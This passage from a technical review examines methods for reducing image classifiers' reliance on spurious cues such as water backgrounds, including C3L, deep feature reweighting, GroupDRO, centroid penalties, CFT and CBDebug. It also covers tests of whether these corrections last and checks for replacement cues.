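On the birds, the stability term alone adds less than three points, while the concept term alone adds more than seven.

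The gain may come more from the detail of the targets than from their independence from the classifier. When Elisha and colleagues had SAM 3 outline the whole object instead of its parts, average accuracy during training on ImageNet-R fell from 83.9% to 81.1%, slightly below the best competing method (81.6%). A variant that used the classifier's own stored maps as targets reached 80.0%. Both kinds of SAM 3 mask are independent of the classifier, but only the masks of parts gave a large improvement. TASS, whose targets are also independent, did worse than stored maps on the birds.

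C3L can also work without the language model and SAM 3. On a dataset where people had already marked object parts, it reached 58.8% with the human masks and 59.1% with its own, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative.

### Better heatmaps and actual reliance

C3L's heatmaps also matched the birds' outlines better than stored heatmaps did. With a ResNet-18, 80.0% of pixels fell on the correct side of the outline, compared with 66.9% for stored heatmaps. Elisha and colleagues made this comparison with Grad-CAM, not the method used in C3L's training, but they note that better localisation is partly expected by design. A network trained to put relevance on the bird will probably do so even if it still relies on the water.

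Adding the same function to every logit can make an attribution map look better without changing any probabilities. Suppose the bird contributes 2 to the waterbird logit and the water contributes 4. If training adds 6 to every logit whenever a bird is visible, the bird's share rises from 33% to 67%, but replacing the water still affects the prediction as much as before. Nobody has shown that C3L's networks do this, but its concept term would reward it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to a network's weights can drastically change its attribution maps.

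*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports that good heatmaps and good generalisation did not always occur together. The experiments used several methods to train networks with masks of the relevant region. On artificial images, the task was to tell one cross from two, and a small box gave away the answer during training but pointed to the wrong answer in testing. Methods that moved the heatmaps off the box also improved accuracy. However, a network trained on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled learned the task well, although its heatmaps still highlighted the box. On real medical images in which disease was correlated with the hospital or the camera view, training with masks improved accuracy after that correlation changed, but heatmap quality was not strongly related to accuracy.

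Guided training can still be useful. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports that training on regions marked by people improved generalisation in tasks such as detecting synthetic faces. The evidence is accuracy on new kinds of images, and C3L needs the same kind of evidence.

Elisha and colleagues tested C3L on photographs of skin conditions, where skin tone is the spurious cue, and on ImageNet images in which one class per task had added noise much more often than the others. C3L reached 60.5% on the skin photographs and 64.2% on the ImageNet images, compared with 38.7% and 31.5% for stored heatmaps. The best of the methods designed to remove bias reached 58.1% and 51.4%.

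These are overall accuracies, so they may partly reflect C3L's generally higher accuracy. Lee and colleagues changed the cue in individual images and counted the new errors, but Elisha and colleagues did not. Moving relevance off the background can't easily explain the improvement, because skin tone and noise are also present inside the concept regions.

C3L also improved accuracy on photographs that differ from the training data. Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on 2,500 photographs, five from each of 500 classes. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that such networks often misclassify, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and places.

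| Network and test set | Before | Stored heatmaps | C3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-A | 8.6% | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-18, ObjectNet | 21.9% | 21.6% | 36.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-A | 13.5% | 13.2% | 30.8% |
| Vision transformer, ObjectNet | 33.9% | 34.5% | 58.0% |

This is better evidence than the heatmaps are that concept training changes what networks rely on, although these test sets vary many things besides the background. But it comes from a single round of fine-tuning, with no new classes and no replay over a sequence of tasks, so it doesn't show that C3L prevents reliance on backgrounds from growing as classes are added.

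The analyst can test that directly by replacing the backgrounds in a fixed set of old-class photographs after every task and counting how many correct answers become wrong. As a control, the analyst can replace water backgrounds with other water backgrounds. Repeating the test on a network trained with plain replay shows how much of the difference is due to C3L.

### When the background is legitimate evidence

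Relying more on the background can make a classifier more accurate. A distant bird on open water is more likely to be a duck than a sparrow, so a classifier that uses the water as evidence will make fewer mistakes wherever ducks and water go together. This reliance becomes a problem if the classifier also has to recognise ducks on grass, or if the background overrides the evidence from a clearly visible bird. The analyst therefore has to know where the developers will use the classifier before deciding whether a drift towards water is harmful.

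Elisha and colleagues chose to stabilise background relevance partly for this reason. They argue that backgrounds carry useful information about pose and scale, and that the language model may omit useful parts of the object, which then count as background. Their experiments don't show whether stabilising works better than suppressing, because the variant that suppressed background relevance also had no replay buffer. That variant still reached 80.9% on the birds, compared with 78.4% for C3L with its buffer but without the stability term.

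## Refitting the last layer and testing whether the correction lasts

Suppose a bird classifier relies too much on water. If its lower layers already represent the birds well, the developers can keep those layers and fit a new last layer on photographs in which the background doesn't predict the kind of bird. The network then relies less on water but still encodes it, so later training could bring the reliance back.

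### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues named this method deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. From photographs left out of that training, pick equal numbers from every group, so that half the waterbirds and half the landbirds are on water. Only these photographs need background labels.
3. Run them through the frozen network, record the activations that enter the last layer, and rescale each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
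4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The water does not help the new layer classify balanced photographs. Half of the backgrounds match the label, so the log-odds of a match are zero, and the best spurious margin is also zero.

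On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and on CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training data, fell by about four points on both, because background and gender help predict the label when the groups have those proportions. The results were close to those of GroupDRO, the leading method at the time, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

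Retraining more of the network on the balanced photographs didn't help. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% by retraining the last block of layers, but only 35.6% by retraining all layers from scratch, presumably because the balanced set is so small. The method also needs good features to start with. Without ImageNet pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose only from 6.9% to 53.9% on Waterbirds, but still reached 85.0% on CelebA, which has far more training images.

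### Core features under near-perfect correlation

Kirichenko and colleagues used artificial images called Dominoes to test whether a network learns the core feature even when it hardly needs it. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn. The bottom half, which determines the label, is harder to learn and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The top half matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

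At 100%, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because they classified images by the top digit whenever the halves disagreed. Yet a new last layer fitted on balanced images recognised the bottom 7s and 9s with 99% accuracy. It also did well on the clothes, but not on the cars and trucks. At 95% and 99%, a refitted last layer recognised all three kinds of picture almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

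The result at 100% correlation needs a control, because features learned only from the top digits might happen to suit the bottom pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks on the top digits alone and refitted the last layer for the bottom pictures. These networks reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. The networks trained on both halves did clearly better only on the 7s and 9s, so their good result on clothes at perfect correlation is no evidence that they learned anything about clothes. When 1% of the pictures were exceptions to the correlation, the networks trained on both halves beat the control on all three.

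### What the new layer can't separate

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. It also lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, and these became the group with the lowest accuracy.

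The new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the units (65% on Waterbirds). Not all of these were necessarily spurious, because the penalty in the fourth step also removes units that duplicate others. Among the units that kept large weights, Le and colleagues found some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight on such a unit can't preserve the lesion signal while removing the patch signal. Spurious and core features often occupy mostly different units, as the Waterbirds counts suggested, but units that encode both limit what refitting can do.

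The accuracies also suggest that the refitted classifier still used the patches. It correctly classified 98.6% of malignant and 95.8% of benign lesions with a patch, compared with 85.8% and 77.7% of those without one. No malignant lesion had a real patch, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some for the balanced set and the test set. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

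### Why a new head can bring the shortcut back

How the last layer, often called the head, weighs features depends on the data it is fitted on. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance between groups separately in the original training data and the refitting data. Refitting significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and it reduced that accuracy when they were worse balanced. If someone later refits the bird classifier's head on ordinary photographs, its reliance on water will probably return.

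Differences in scale can make it worse. Among the heads that classify all the training images correctly, logistic regression with a weak penalty on squared weights favours the one with the smallest weights. If v_k is the contribution of direction k to the score, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the activations in that direction, the total size of the weights is

Σ_k v_k² / σ_k²

If the background activations vary five times as much as the shape activations, a penalty on squared weights is 25 times smaller for the same contribution from the background. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this advantage by whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. On Waterbirds, whitening raised a new head's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without any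 background labels, and it also improved deep feature reweighting. But whitening helps only if the spurious feature is among those that vary most, which it may not be.

GroupDRO trains the whole network, so one might expect its correction to go deeper. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it (the letters stand for distributionally robust optimisation). Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises

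max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

so the network can't make up for errors on waterbirds on land by doing better on waterbirds on water. It works only if something keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly, since otherwise the loss is close to zero in every group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained it to convergence on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, exactly as with ordinary training. With a strong penalty on the weights it reached 86.7%, and with early stopping 88.3%.

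Even so, most of the gain seems to come from the head. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with GroupDRO on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. After they gave both networks new heads fitted on balanced data, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. GroupDRO's features were no better for recognising birds than the ordinary ones. If GroupDRO's features also encode the background just as clearly, a head fitted on biased data should perform about as badly on either set.

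### A biased head on a corrected network

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this on CelebA's hair-colour task, where gender is the spurious attribute. They trained ResNet-18 networks by several methods, froze everything below the head and fitted a new head on the original biased training data. GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own head and 40.7% with the new one. The ordinarily trained network reached 40.0% with a new head, so almost none of GroupDRO's advantage remained. A linear probe recovered gender from the GroupDRO network with 92.5% accuracy.

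The result depends on how common the classes are as well as on the change of head. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a head fitted on the original data tends to predict "not blond" when the evidence is weak. This lowers accuracy on blond men, usually the worst group, whether or not the head uses gender. Deng and colleagues also fitted heads on balanced data, and GroupDRO then reached 81.3%. But they balanced the classes as well as gender and used a different fitting procedure, so we can't tell how much of the 40-point gap is due to gender.

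### The centroid penalty

Deng and colleagues then tried to change the features themselves. For each hair colour, they compute the average activations (the centroid) of the men and of the women, and penalise the distance between the two during training:

penalty = (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, men) − μ(c, women)‖² / d

Here C is the number of classes, d is the number of activations, and μ(c, men) is the centroid of the men in class c. In most experiments they added 20 times this penalty to the usual loss. Suppose a layer has two activations that average (2, 1) for blond men, (0, 1) for blond women, (3, 0) for dark-haired men and (2, 0) for dark-haired women. The squared distances between men and women are 4 for blond hair and 1 for dark hair, so the penalty is ½ · (4/2 + 1/2) = 1.25. The difference between blond and dark hair doesn't add to the penalty, which only compares men and women with the same hair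 colour.

During training, the method computes the centroids from small batches of images. A random batch of 128 CelebA portraits contains about one blond man on average. When a batch has fewer than two, the method uses a stored average from earlier batches, which may be out of date.

The activations can still encode gender when the penalty is low. Suppose that among blond people one activation takes the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 for four men and 3, −1, −1 and −1 for four women. Both averages are zero, so the penalty is zero, but the rule "positive means man" is right for six of the eight. The penalty can also fall without any information about gender being removed. Halving all the activations and doubling the weights of the head reduces the penalty to a quarter but leaves the predictions unchanged. Tests that don't use the centroids are therefore better evidence than the penalty's value.

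With the penalty, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy under a new biased head rose from 40.7% to 64.1%. This gain is well above the standard deviation over three seeds, which was at most 3.5 points. The gender probe's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. Gender was still recoverable to some extent, because a probe that always predicted "woman" would score about 58%, the share of women in the training set.

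### Thirty more epochs of ordinary training

In their second durability test, Deng and colleagues took each finished network with its own head and trained all the layers for 30 more epochs on the original data, using ordinary training with no correction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in the first three columns and the gender probe's accuracy in the last.

| Original training | Own head | New biased head | After 30 more epochs | Gender probe |
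|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 42.6% | 80.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 91.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting, with penalty | 81.9% | 44.4% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| GroupDRO, with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

Without the penalty, both corrections disappeared. Deep feature reweighting fell from 80.6% to 43.7%, and GroupDRO from 86.3% to 42.6%. With the penalty, deep feature reweighting kept much more of its gain, falling from 81.9% to 63.5%, but GroupDRO still fell from 88.0% to 44.4%. Three other methods, which search for the exceptions without group labels, ended between 42.8% and 46.9% with or without the penalty.

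The 63.5% is the only encouraging result in this test, but its standard deviation over three seeds was 12.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the gain from the penalty would include zero. The result is also hard to explain, because the same networks did badly with a new biased head (44.4%). Their frozen features evidently still allowed a head to use gender. GroupDRO with the penalty shows the reverse pattern, doing well with a new head but collapsing after more training. Until someone repeats the experiment with more seeds, the safest conclusion is that no method's correction reliably lasts through 30 epochs of ordinary training on the biased data.

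The table also shows that a probe can't replace either test. With the penalty, gender was harder to recover after deep feature reweighting (67.5%) than after GroupDRO (72.2%), but a new biased head did 20 points worse after deep feature reweighting.

### Running the two tests

To run both tests on a corrected bird classifier, a team needs the original training photographs and a test set with enough birds on unusual backgrounds.

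1. Save the corrected checkpoint. Record its worst-group accuracy and how much its predicted probabilities change when land replaces water.
2. Freeze all the layers below the head, and fit a new head from random weights on the original, biased photographs.
3. Fit a control head with the same procedure, the same number of photographs and the same proportion of waterbirds, but with backgrounds that are unrelated to the birds. The gap in worst-group accuracy between the two heads then comes from the correlation with the background, not from the class proportions.
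4. Return to the saved checkpoint, unfreeze every layer and resume ordinary training on the original photographs. Use the learning rate and number of epochs planned for real updates, and record worst-group accuracy after every epoch.
5. Do the same with a network that never had the correction. If the corrected network ends up at the same level, the correction has gone.
6. Replace the backgrounds again at the end of each run, and fit a probe for water on balanced photographs.
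7. Repeat everything, including the correction itself, with several seeds.

If the next update will use different photographs, the team should use those in steps 2 and 4 instead. The tests on the original data are deliberately harsh, because the correlation that caused the problem is still as strong in that data as it was in the original training.

A classifier that passes the test with a new head but fails after resumed training can still serve as a frozen feature extractor. If its developers fine-tune it, they should repeat the correction.

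### Whether an unused feature is harmless

A spurious feature arguably doesn't matter as long as the head ignores it, because a feature with no weight can't affect the prediction, however well a probe recovers it. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly locate the problem in the weights that the last layer gives to the features, not in the features themselves.

This is a good argument for a network that nobody will train again. It can also hold for one that is updated often, if the team keeps its balanced photographs and refits the head after every update. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a balanced head on the ordinarily trained network reached 83.3%, which suggests that biased training doesn't destroy the core features and that refitting would recover most of the lost accuracy. They did not test this after the 30 extra epochs, though doing so would take little compute.

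The argument is weaker when other people will fine-tune the network or fit their own heads. They may not know about the spurious feature or may lack balanced data, and the work on bias transfer showed that an inherited feature can affect a new task. The argument also fails if the same units carry both the core and the spurious feature, as in the skin classifier, because the head can't put less weight on one without putting less on the other.

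However, removing a feature can harm a later task that needs it. Deng and colleagues froze the networks they had trained to recognise blond hair and fitted new heads to recognise smiles. With the penalty, three of the six methods got worse on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Deep feature reweighting gained 0.8 points of worst-group accuracy but lost 1.5 points of overall accuracy. Ordinary training improved slightly, while GroupDRO's overall accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.4% and its worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6%.

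Probes for other attributes suggest a reason. With GroupDRO, the penalty lowered the accuracy of a lipstick probe from 88.4% to 67.8%, which is unsurprising because lipstick is strongly correlated with gender. But the penalty also removed information that has little to do with gender. For another method, accuracy on open mouths fell from 74.3% to 61.2%, although the correlation between open mouths and gender is only 0.10. An open mouth is a clue to a smile, and the methods that lost the most accuracy on open mouths generally lost the most on smiles, across the six tested. For GroupDRO, accuracy on open mouths fell by only 0.3 points.

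A team that plans to use such a penalty on a network meant for several tasks should therefore list the features the other tasks need and probe for each one before and after applying the penalty. For the bird classifier, the list would include water if the developers plan to add a "lake" class.

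## Correcting a model through its attributions and checking for replacement cues

If a bird classifier's attributions highlight water, developers can use that finding to correct the classifier. They usually search the attributions for a spurious feature, by hand or with a program, then penalise or remove it, train the network again, and repeat the process with new attributions. Each round addresses only the cues that the latest attributions revealed, so the network can still reduce its training loss by using any other cue that correlates with the label.

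### Concept-guided fine-tuning

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) automates the loop for vision transformers. Its method, CFT, gets concept masks from a language model and a segmentation model, as C3L does. It then compares the marked regions with the network's relevance map, which it computes with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

Let Φ_p be the relevance of patch p, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss has three terms:

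L_concept = −average of log Φ_p over the concept patches

L_background = −average of log(1 − Φ_p) over all other patches

L_class = −log(probability of the class that the network itself predicts)

L = 0.8 · (0.5 · L_concept + 1.2 · L_background) + 0.2 · L_class

The first term pulls the relevance of concept patches towards 1, and the second pushes the relevance of background patches towards 0. A background patch with a relevance of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum that the second term averages, and one with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.30. Unlike C3L, CFT therefore suppresses background relevance directly.

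The third term needs no labels and is meant to keep the predictions stable while the other two terms reshape the maps. Elisha and colleagues warn that without it, the maps resemble the object's outline but accuracy drops severely. When they left it out for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 24.1% to 18.0% on ImageNet-A.

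They fine-tuned on only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They then tested three transformers and a convolutional network, separately for these 500 classes and the other 500. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test set | Classes in the fine-tuning set | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.31 | +7.98 |
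| ObjectNet | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.38 | +0.83 |

Elisha and colleagues conclude from the gains on the other classes that CFT does not merely replace one set of cues with another. The gains show that the network learned more than the particular parts of 500 kinds of object, but a replacement cue could also be common to all classes. For example, the network could start relying on the typical colours inside the object's outline, which would help more with new backgrounds than with sketches. To rule this out, they would have to edit such cues one at a time.

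The concept lists can also protect a spurious cue. Elisha and colleagues give water as an example of useful evidence for a duck, and their filter for rare concepts wouldn't remove it, because water appears with most ducks. If the language model lists water, the first loss term will reward the network for putting relevance on it. The developers of a bird classifier should therefore read the lists before training.

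Most of the gain on ImageNet-A came from suppressing the background. ViT-B's accuracy was 19.1% without the background term and 24.1% without the concept term. Smaller differences, such as the 1.9-point advantage of concept masks over masks of the whole object, are hard to interpret because the paper lists accuracies between 24.1% and 27.8% for ViT-B with CFT on this test set.

### Rejecting concepts by name

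A person can also decide which features to remove. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, designed a method for this called CBDebug. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for a list of concepts and then compute the class from those scores, usually as a weighted sum with few non-zero weights. A user reads through the concepts, rejects those that don't belong to the object, and CBDebug removes them. It then retrains the model in three steps:

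1. Record how active each rejected concept is in every training image.
2. Shuffle the class labels to make a second dataset in which they are unrelated to the rejected concepts. Train a classifier to estimate the probability η that a combination of label and activations comes from the shuffled set, and give each image the weight η/(1 − η).
3. Add rejected concepts to some of the images with low weights, without changing their labels. For instance, paste bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

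Ideally, the weight in the second step is the number of images a combination would have if class and background were independent, divided by the number it actually has. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds among its 4,795 training images, so if the two were independent, 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 waterbirds would be on land. There are 56, so each should get a weight of 14.7. In one user's session, CBDebug gave them an average weight of 7.1. With the average weights for all four groups, 39% of the waterbirds and 88% of the landbirds are on land, compared with 5% and 95% before weighting. The correlation between class and background is much weaker but not gone.

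Six computer science students tested CBDebug on two kinds of model. PIP-Net's concepts are recurring image patches, and retraining updates the whole network. Post-hoc CBM's concepts are words, and retraining changes only the final weights. The second dataset, MetaShift, contains photographs of cats and dogs in which the kind of animal is correlated with being indoors or outdoors. Worst-group accuracies were:

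| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone harmed Post-hoc CBM, probably because that model uses only 10 to 30 concepts and too few good ones were left. CBDebug did best overall, but its score of 51.9% on Post-hoc CBM has a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and reweighting without the third step reached 55.6%. The users also agreed on only about half of that model's concepts. When Enouen and Galhotra replaced the users with a language model, worst-group accuracy on CelebA's hair-colour task rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

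### From "bookcase" to "bedroom"

Ordinary retraining often fails because a new cue replaces the old one. In the original Post-hoc CBM for MetaShift, "bookcase" was among the five most important concepts for "cat". After removal and ordinary retraining, "bedroom" had replaced it in the top five. Both concepts are closely tied to being indoors, and worst-group accuracy barely changed. On Waterbirds, "bamboo" similarly replaced "forest" and "tree". *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a related problem, the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which correcting one shortcut increases reliance on another.

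The layers below the final weights were frozen, so the model must already have encoded bedrooms. The fitting procedure favours a short list of concepts, so using that information would have added little while "bookcase" served the same purpose. Because users see only the concepts that a model uses, they could reject every spurious concept shown and still miss the replacement.

A small invented model shows why the old scores can't predict this. Its score for "cat" is a weighted sum of four concepts. In an indoor photograph of a cat, "whiskers", "bookcase" and "red" have the value 1 and "bedroom" has the value 0.8. Outdoors, the two room concepts have the values −1 and −0.8. "Red" is unrelated to the class. To add 2 to the score indoors, "bookcase" needs a weight of 2 and "bedroom" a weight of 2.5, so a penalty on the total size of the weights favours "bookcase". If retraining restores the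 same contribution from the room, the attributions for the indoor cat are:

| | Original | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bookcase | 2 | removed | removed |
| Bedroom | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score of a cat outdoors | −1 | 1 | −1 |

"Bedroom" and "red" both start with an attribution of zero, but only "bedroom" becomes important. Testing the model straight after the removal would also mislead an analyst, because the model classifies the outdoor cat correctly then but gets it wrong again after retraining. The correlation between "bedroom" and "bookcase" would have been a better warning than either concept's attribution.

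CBDebug reduces this problem because its weights make the label depend less on "bookcase", and therefore less on whatever appears with bookcases. After CBDebug, none of the top five concepts for cats or dogs was strongly correlated with being indoors. But the list for "cat" included "bird", and the list for dark hair on CelebA included "granite", "mirror" and "house". These concepts may not be substitutes for the rejected cue, but they aren't parts of cats or hair.

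In theory, a complete set of edits would solve the problem, because if a network's predictions stay the same no matter how any of the shortcuts change, only the core features can determine them. But *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that real data contain several shortcuts and any available set of edits covers only some of them.

### Negative scores that become main evidence

Removing features can also turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* found this effect in retraining tests that delete the highest-scoring features from every image. In the paper, a feature is secondary evidence for a class if it carries information about that class but more about another. Its theorem states that the feature's information about the first class increases after the deletion.

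Suppose a dataset has 100 ducks, 100 gulls and 100 sparrows. White wings appear on 25 of the ducks, all of the gulls and none of the sparrows. White wings lower the probability of "duck" from 33% to 20%, so white wings get a negative score for ducks. For gulls they are the top-ranked feature, so the test deletes them from every gull. White wings then remain only on the 25 ducks, and a retrained network can use them to identify a duck with certainty. The information that white wings give about whether a bird is a duck rises from 0.04 to 0.14 bits.

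However, the theorem can fail even when its stated conditions are met. If only 5 ducks had white wings, the information would fall from 0.17 to 0.03 bits, because the absence of white wings would no longer help rule out gulls. The proof uses an approximation that is accurate only when few images lose the feature, and here a third of the images do. Even so, white wings would still change from evidence against "duck" to proof of it.

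A lot of information can survive the deletion of pixels with high attribution scores. A digit classifier retrained after removing the 90% of pixels with the highest integrated-gradients scores reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% after random removal. Negative scores may not be the only reason for the high accuracy, since the pattern of deleted pixels can itself reveal the digit.

A correction can also create a new misleading cue if it treats the classes differently. Suppose the developers erase the water behind waterbirds because the attributions for that class highlighted it, but leave the landbird photographs unchanged. In Waterbirds, 184 landbirds would still have water behind them, so a water background would always indicate a landbird. The developers should vary the backgrounds in both classes.

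### Explanation-based and group-based corrections compared

Delzer and Bender compared three explanation-based corrections with two methods that rely on group labels, deep feature reweighting and GroupDRO. P-ClArC uses a concept vector to project the spurious feature out of a layer's activations. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its squared sensitivity to that vector. Both need labels showing which images contain the spurious feature.

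The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't need such labels. A generative model alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the class really changed. For example, if a watermark is made bolder and the classifier predicts a smile, the teacher answers that the person still isn't smiling. The altered image is added to the training set with its original label.

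The tests used five datasets, four of them in two versions. They included CelebA portraits and microscope images of tissue from two hospitals. Except in the smallest dataset, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. Delzer and Bender report the average accuracy over the four groups in each dataset. The table gives the mean of these results for all nine versions, and for the five versions in which they could also obtain group labels automatically:

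| Method | Nine versions, true labels | Five versions, true labels | Five versions, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD was best in six of the nine cases. RR-ClArC did better than P-ClArC in eight, which agrees with earlier results. Deep feature reweighting did not match its strong earlier results, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Without held-out photographs, it had to reuse training images, which in most cases the network already classified perfectly. GroupDRO was also at a disadvantage because it started from a biased network, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

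The automatic labels came from spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar relevance maps so that a person can identify the strategies a network uses. The analysis worked almost perfectly when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. It produced no usable labels for gender, and in the watermark data only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. The table leaves out the four versions in which the analysis failed, so it understates this problem.

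CFKD doesn't require group labels, but it needs a reliable teacher. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert. With four altered images for each original, an expert would have had to judge about 4,000 images in most of the datasets. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

The comparison measured reliance on only one chosen cue per dataset, so replacement cues could easily go unnoticed. The relevance analysis sometimes grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender, and tissue images by a black bar instead of the hospital's colour cast. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these other cues, so they couldn't test whether the corrected networks relied on them.

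### Choosing where to correct and what to retest

The layer at which a correction acts can matter too. Wang and Lu ran a classifier on an image with a cue and on a copy without it. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the copy. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction. In 86% to 93% of cases, the replacement stopped working at some later layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, because the cue's influence had spread to other positions. Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in". It concerns depth within a single forward pass, so it doesn't mean that a cue becomes harder to remove as training continues. A late correction at the cue's original position may miss its influence, but refitting the last layer can change how the network uses activations from every position.

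Wherever the correction acts, the developers should look for replacement cues both before and after retraining. Before retraining, they can list the features that the model barely uses but that are correlated with the rejected one. After it, they should inspect a fresh set of attributions and repeat the test for those features. The test images need to vary the whole attribute. If the model now relies on bedrooms instead of bookcases, moving the same cats outdoors would reveal this, but removing the bookcases from the photographs would not. If the developers plan further updates, they should repeat these checks after the durability tests with a new head and with resumed training, because a replacement may appear only then.
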